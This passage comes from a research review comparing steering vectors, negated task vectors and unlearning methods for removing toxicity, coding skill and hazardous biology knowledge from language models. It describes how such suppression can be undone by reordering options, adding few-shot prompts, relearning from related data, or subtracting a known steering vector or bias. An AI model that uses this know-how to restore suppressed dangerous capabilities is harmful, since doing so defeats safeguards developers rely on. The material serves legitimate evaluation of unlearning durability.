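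The comparison also gave the task vector more freedom to change the model, because training set its values at every layer, while the steering vector was an average applied at one layer. When Xu and colleagues removed these differences by editing a single layer and training both kinds of edit with the same objective, weight changes no longer consistently did better than steering. They scored each edit from 0 to 2 on how well it made the models express a concept in fluent, relevant replies.

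| Same layer, same training objective | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Difference of averages (no training) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Trained steering vector | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| LoRA | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| Full change to one matrix | 1.45 | 1.13 |

The trained steering vector did about as well as the weight changes in Gemma and clearly better in Qwen. These edits added a concept, so the result may not hold for subtraction, but it shows that a comparison can depend a lot on whether the steering vector is trained.

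A larger benchmark, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It tested 23 methods for adding concepts to two Gemma 2 models, including LoRA and full fine-tuning. The benchmark varied the strength of each adjustable method and plotted the effect against the side effects, which the suppression experiments did not do. Trained steering methods tended to have better trade-offs than untrained ones, but no steering method beat a well-written prompt without causing more side effects. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Perin and colleagues included a prompt as a baseline, so it is unclear whether either kind of subtraction works better than prompting the model to avoid the unwanted behavior.

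*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) also compared steering with fine-tuning, using steering and LoRA to make Llama 3.1 8B more truthful with the same number of training examples for each. Steering worked better at every number of examples, and LoRA damaged other abilities more as the number grew. The paper used the small sets of paired examples that are typical for steering, and LoRA might benefit more from a large dataset. The paper also added the LoRA module instead of subtracting one.

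In both suppression experiments, ordinary task vectors and steering were baselines for a method the researchers had invented. Researchers have more reason to tune their own method carefully than to look for the best version of a competitor. *Steer2Edit* shows how large the effect can be, since it beat steering comfortably in its own paper but broke a model in another group's paper. This bias should matter less for the comparison between task vectors and steering, because neither group of researchers had a reason to favor one baseline over the other.

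The models are small and fairly old by the standards of 2026. Wang and colleagues also tested Model Surgery on Llama 2 70B, where it lowered the ToxiGen score from 84.2 to 67.7. That is a drop of about a fifth, compared with half in the 7B model. On RealToxicityPrompts it still removed about three quarters of the toxicity. They did not test the task vector or the probe on the larger model, so the two could rank differently there.

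## Reducing a skill compared with removing it

A low score on a coding test can mean that an edit removed the ability to program or that the model has merely stopped using it. A developer who wants a model to lose a dangerous skill therefore needs to know which of three outcomes an edit achieves:

- **Not shown:** the model does not display the skill when people prompt it in ordinary ways.
- **Not elicited:** rewording the request, adding worked examples or trying to trick the model does not bring the skill out either.
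- **Not cheaply relearned:** training the skill back in takes about as long as teaching it to a model that never had it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, distinguish in a similar way between ordinary use, attacks that need no knowledge of the forgotten material, and relearning. They also give a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether an organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and let U(θ) be the weights after unlearning. The fact is gone only if

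I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, which is zero when the weights reveal nothing about the answer. No test can establish this for a large model. Researchers can only try to bring the knowledge back, and a failed attempt is evidence of removal but not proof.

Perin and colleagues' experiments are relevant to the second outcome because both task vectors and steering suppressed traits explicitly requested in a system prompt. However, the experiments covered traits rather than skills and used only one kind of request.

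### Steering against coding ability

The most direct test of negative steering on a skill is by van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They ran Llama 2 7B Chat on 5,000 samples each of ordinary text, general code and Python, and averaged the residual stream at the last token of each sample. They then steered one layer at a time with

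h_new = h + α(v_text − v_code)

which subtracts the code average and adds the text average. As a control, they shuffled the entries of each vector. A shuffled vector changes the activations by the same total amount but in an unrelated direction.

Accuracy was measured as how often the model's top guess for the next token was correct, relative to the unsteered model, on 500,000 tokens of text and 500,000 of code. A 10 percent loss of accuracy on code came with only a 3 percent loss on text. At layer 15, a 40 percent loss on code came with a 20 percent loss on text. The weaker edit therefore reduced accuracy on code about three times as much as on text, while the stronger one reduced it only twice as much. Shuffled vectors did about as well as real ones at the less effective layers, so the vector's direction mattered only at the more effective layers.

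Van der Weij and colleagues expected a narrow skill to be easier to suppress than a broad one, but suppressing Python alone gave nearly the same trade-off as suppressing code in general. This may be because Python made up much of the code in Llama 2's training data, so the two tests measured almost the same thing. Meta has not published that data, and the researchers did not try a rarer language. Steering against code at layer 0 made the model better at predicting code, for reasons the researchers could only speculate about. A developer who picks a layer without testing it could therefore strengthen the skill.

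Selective pruning, an earlier method that Schoots helped develop, removes neurons that matter more for code than for text. It was substantially more effective than steering. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) later used it as the baseline for unlearning math and coding. Neuron Adjust, one of the new methods in that paper, also starts from a difference of averages, but it compares the averages neuron by neuron and adjusts only the 0.5 to 3 percent of neurons whose average activation rises most on the unwanted skill. The reported scores are the best of three runs, so a typical run would probably do somewhat worse.

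Van der Weij and colleagues reduced coding accuracy without reaching even the first outcome. The steered model still correctly predicted 60 percent as many code tokens as before. Next-token accuracy is also a loose measure of programming skill. The test supplies the correct code before every guess, so mistakes never accumulate. A model that writes a whole program has to build on its own mistakes, so its programs might fail far more often than its token accuracy would lead us to expect. But a model can also miss many of the original programmer's tokens and still write code that works. Van der Weij and colleagues say they don't know whether a 20 percent loss of coding accuracy would make a dangerous model any safer.

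### Suppressing features that represent biology

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, used a more selective form of steering. From the directions, or features, in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, they chose ones that were active on hazardous biology texts and rarely active on Wikipedia. If feature i has strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ, their edit replaces any positive fᵢ with a negative number −c:

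h_new = h − (fᵢ + c)dᵢ if fᵢ > 0, and h_new = h otherwise

Setting the feature to zero removes it exactly, but doing so had no noticeable effect on the model's answers. The edit worked only when it pushed the feature well below zero, to values the feature never takes on its own. This makes it hard to interpret the edit as deleting a piece of knowledge.

Farrell and colleagues tested two small Gemma models on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Because a model can get one answer in four right by guessing, they kept only the questions that it answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. For the older Gemma model, that left 172 of 1,273 questions. Editing 10 to 20 features made the newer model fail a significant proportion of its remaining questions. They compared this edit with RMU, a fine-tuning method that disrupts a model's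 activations on hazardous text. Both methods could lower the biology score by similar amounts. The feature edit did more harm to answers on unrelated exams, but seemed to do less harm to the prediction of ordinary web text.

Several of their checks suggest that a lower score did not always mean lost knowledge:

- For 39 of the 172 questions, the older model chose the correct answer in every order even when it could not see the question. Those items partly test whether a model can spot a likely-looking answer.
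- Editing one feature could make the model fail a question in all 24 orders of the options, or in as few as two. In the latter case, the model still answered correctly in the other 22, so simply reordering the options brought the knowledge back.
- In the older model, pushing the activations in random directions whenever the biology features were active worked as well as using the features' own directions. The edit may therefore have detected biology questions and then disrupted the model's processing of them. In the newer model, random directions worked much less well.

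Farrell and colleagues conclude that the original knowledge remains in the weights. They suggest the method could still be useful when people can reach a model only through a company's service.

Later work has kept the basic procedure. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) makes the edit conditional, and *SAEBench* (2025) uses the procedure to compare autoencoders. The *SAEBench* score is the lowest biology accuracy that any edit reaches while the model keeps more than 99 percent of its correct answers on unrelated subjects. This strictly limits damage, but the score still measures only the first outcome.

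### A task vector in an unlearning benchmark

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of unlearning with task vectors in language models. They fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model on news articles and another on the Harry Potter books, then tried eight methods of making each model forget some or all of that text. For the task vector method, they trained the fine-tuned model further on the material to forget, then subtracted the resulting change in its weights. They also trained reference models without that material.

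The scores measure how closely the model's output matches the original text or the correct answer. The first two columns for each dataset cover material to forget, and the third covers related facts to keep.

| | News: exact text | News: facts | News: facts to keep | Books: exact text | Books: facts | Books: facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
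| Never saw the material | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Negated task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 | 99.7 | 52.4 | 64.7 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The negated task vector left the models almost unchanged. They could still recite the material, so the edit did not achieve the first outcome. The paper's introduction calls task vectors especially effective at removing memorized text, but its results contradict this.

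A likely reason is that the models had already learned the material. The Harry Potter model could reproduce the books almost perfectly before the extra training, so that training could add little. Ilharco and colleagues had found that negation removes little when fine-tuning adds little. The strength of the edit is also unclear, because the paper's formula subtracts the vector once, while its appendix lists a coefficient of 512. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) describes task vectors as easy to implement but sensitive to such settings.

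The method called Who's Harry Potter uses the same further-trained copy but subtracts its predictions instead of its weights. If p is the original model's probability for a token and p_copy is the copy's, the new value is

p_new = p − α(p_copy − p)

Subtracting predictions nearly eliminated recitation of the books, with a small loss of the facts the model was meant to keep. The copy therefore contained a usable difference that weight subtraction failed to exploit. But the model could still answer questions about the books, and for news it lost half of what it should have kept.

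### Whether training brings the skill back

Many unlearning methods reach the first outcome but not the second or third. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested RMU and another method that looked successful on standard benchmarks. Adding five worked examples to the prompt or rephrasing the question in simple ways could raise accuracy on the supposedly forgotten material more than tenfold. Training on unrelated data restored almost all of the original performance.

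A simple relearning test has a flaw, because training on the forgotten facts may teach them again. Deeb and Roger avoid this by splitting the facts into two groups that reveal nothing about each other. They make the model forget both, retrain it on 628 questions from the first group, and test it on 157 from the second. They then calculate

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

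with both accuracies measured on the second group. In Llama 3 8B, the rate was at least 88 percent for every method they tested, provided that the facts came from the model's original training and the unlearning had done little other damage. Retraining on some facts had brought back others that it never mentioned, so the unlearning had mostly hidden them.

Results differed for invented birthdays that the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning, with recovery rates below 35 percent for two of the three methods. Fine-tuned knowledge may therefore be easier to remove than knowledge from the original training. If so, benchmarks such as MUSE, which teach a model the material by fine-tuning shortly before trying to remove it, may make unlearning look more durable than it would be for a skill learned in the original training.

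Later studies found the same weakness in other methods:

- In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent lowered a model's score from 78.9 to zero, and relearning returned it to 78.2.
- *BLUR* (2025) reports that training on harmless text always reversed some of the unlearning, and that text with more overlap with the forgotten material reversed more.
- *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also recovers forgotten content by training on separate, harmless data, and identifies similar syntax as an overlooked cause.
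- *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that scored far better than most rivals on forgetting facts about fictional authors, but reports that both it and its strongest competitor suffer under relearning.

These results come from methods that train a model to forget, so they don't directly show what happens after negation. Deeb and Roger's test also doesn't work well for skills. Training a model on half of a set of programming problems teaches it to program, which helps with the other half whether or not any hidden skill remains. For a skill, the natural comparison is between how fast the edited model learns it and how fast a model that never had it does.

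Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, made this comparison for a negated task vector, using models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. In simulation, they tried to remove ten skills one at a time, such as opening a drawer or turning on a stove. At full strength, negation suppressed five skills while the model kept a reasonable share of the others. Three skills resisted suppression, and in the other two cases the model lost all its skills.

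They then chose a strength for each of the five suppressed skills and tested the suppression from new starting positions. The robot failed in all 100 attempts at those skills. This is strong evidence for the first outcome and shows that the suppression did not depend on particular starting positions. But the models kept on average only 52 percent of their performance on the other nine skills, with a range of 4 to 78 percent.

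For the relearning test, they retrained the edited model to open the drawer and compared it with the model from before the robot training:

| Success at opening the drawer | No retraining | 250 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After negation | 0% | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| Never trained on the task | 0% | 0% | 100% | 95% |

After 250 steps, the edited model succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts and the untrained model in none. That gap is too large to be due to chance, and the researchers take it as a sign that negation had masked the skill without erasing it. However, the untrained model had caught up by 500 steps, and the test covered only one skill and one training run.

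The comparison also favors the edited model because it kept some of its training on nine other tasks with the same robot. Much of what it had learned about moving the arm would help it open a drawer, even if none of the drawer skill survived. A fairer comparison would use a model trained on those nine tasks but never on the drawer. Wang, Guo and colleagues trained such a model for another experiment but did not include it in this one. The result makes full removal unlikely, but it does not show how much of the skill survived.

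In the CLIP experiments, negating the task vector pushed digit recognition well below chance. This suggests that some of the ability survived, because a model that couldn't recognize digits at all would score at about chance. Neither subtracting task vectors nor subtracting steering vectors has been shown to remove a skill completely.

### What a fresh probe can still detect

Another way to look for hidden information is to train a new probe on the edited activations. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) did this for toxicity in Qwen2.5-7B in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They edited the final-layer activation at the end of each prompt from RealToxicityPrompts, then trained a probe to tell whether the prompt was toxic. They also tested an attacker who knew the edit and reversed it before probing.

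| Edit | Probe accuracy | After reversing the edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | |
| Mean matching | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Activation addition | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| MiMiC | 71.3% | 84.9% |
| Simai and colleagues' autoencoder | 77.1% | 77.1% |

A prompt's topic alone predicts its toxicity 71.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. MiMiC, which adjusts both the average and the spread of the activations, therefore seemed to remove all information about toxicity except what the topic reveals. But reversing MiMiC restored almost all of the lost information.

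For ordinary steering, simple algebra gives much of the answer without an experiment. Suppose a linear probe calls an activation toxic when w · h > b. After steering, h becomes h′ = h − αv, and the probe

w · h′ > b − α(w · v)

gives exactly the same answers as before. Subtracting a constant vector moves all the activations together, so it removes no information at that layer, however large α is. Projection can remove information, because it can move different activations to the same point.

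By the same reasoning, a constant shift should have left the probe's accuracy at 86.8 percent, but in the table it rose to 100. The researchers probably shifted toxic and harmless activations in opposite directions, as one would to convert each kind into the other. A probe could then detect which shift an activation had received.

In a separate test of the model's writing, activation addition cut the average toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.076 and raised perplexity from 3.4 to 4.0. This kind of edit can thus make a model write less toxic text while its activations still distinguish toxic prompts from harmless ones, so lower toxicity in the output is not evidence that the model has lost the distinction. Keeping the distinction may be useful, because a model may need to recognize an abusive prompt to respond well.

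The autoencoder was hard to reverse because it compresses each activation to 512 numbers and discards the remaining information. However, using its output directly during text generation raised perplexity to 2,807. Simai and colleagues got usable text by adding only the difference between the autoencoder's toxic and non-toxic versions to the original activation, but the probe results above are for the direct method.

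### What permanence means

Anyone who has the weights of a steered model can skip the steering step and recover the original model exactly, without any training. Negative steering therefore cannot achieve the third outcome against such a person, however well it works while it is on. When a company runs the model and shows users only its text, users cannot turn the steering off, but they may be able to get around it with other prompts.

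Storing a constant steering vector in the model file as a bias prevents people from accidentally running the model without it. However, someone who knows the vector can still subtract the bias, and further training can cancel its effect.

A negated task vector travels with every copy of the edited model, but it is exactly reversible, apart from rounding, for anyone who has the vector and knows λ:

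(θ − λτ) + λτ = θ

Someone who doesn't have the vector can still weaken the edit by training the model, even by accident. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains this in terms of task vectors. Unlearning changes the weights by one vector and later fine-tuning adds another, and in the paper's experiments the two pointed in opposite directions. For example, if unlearning moves the weights by (−4, 0) and later training moves them by (3, 2), the total change is (−1, 2), so three quarters of the original edit is gone. The person training the model may have wanted only the change in the second component.

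The paper proposes adding a penalty during unlearning that makes the forgetting less sensitive to later fine-tuning. In its tests on hazardous knowledge, adding the penalty preserved the edit better than negative preference optimization alone. Plain negation lacks this protection because developers compute the vector without accounting for later training.

Even an irreversible weight edit would affect only the edited copies. The original weights of Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen are public, so anyone who wants the suppressed skill can download the unedited model. Irreversibility matters most when the developer has never released the original weights, or when the aim is to keep ordinary users of the edited model from restoring the skill by accident.
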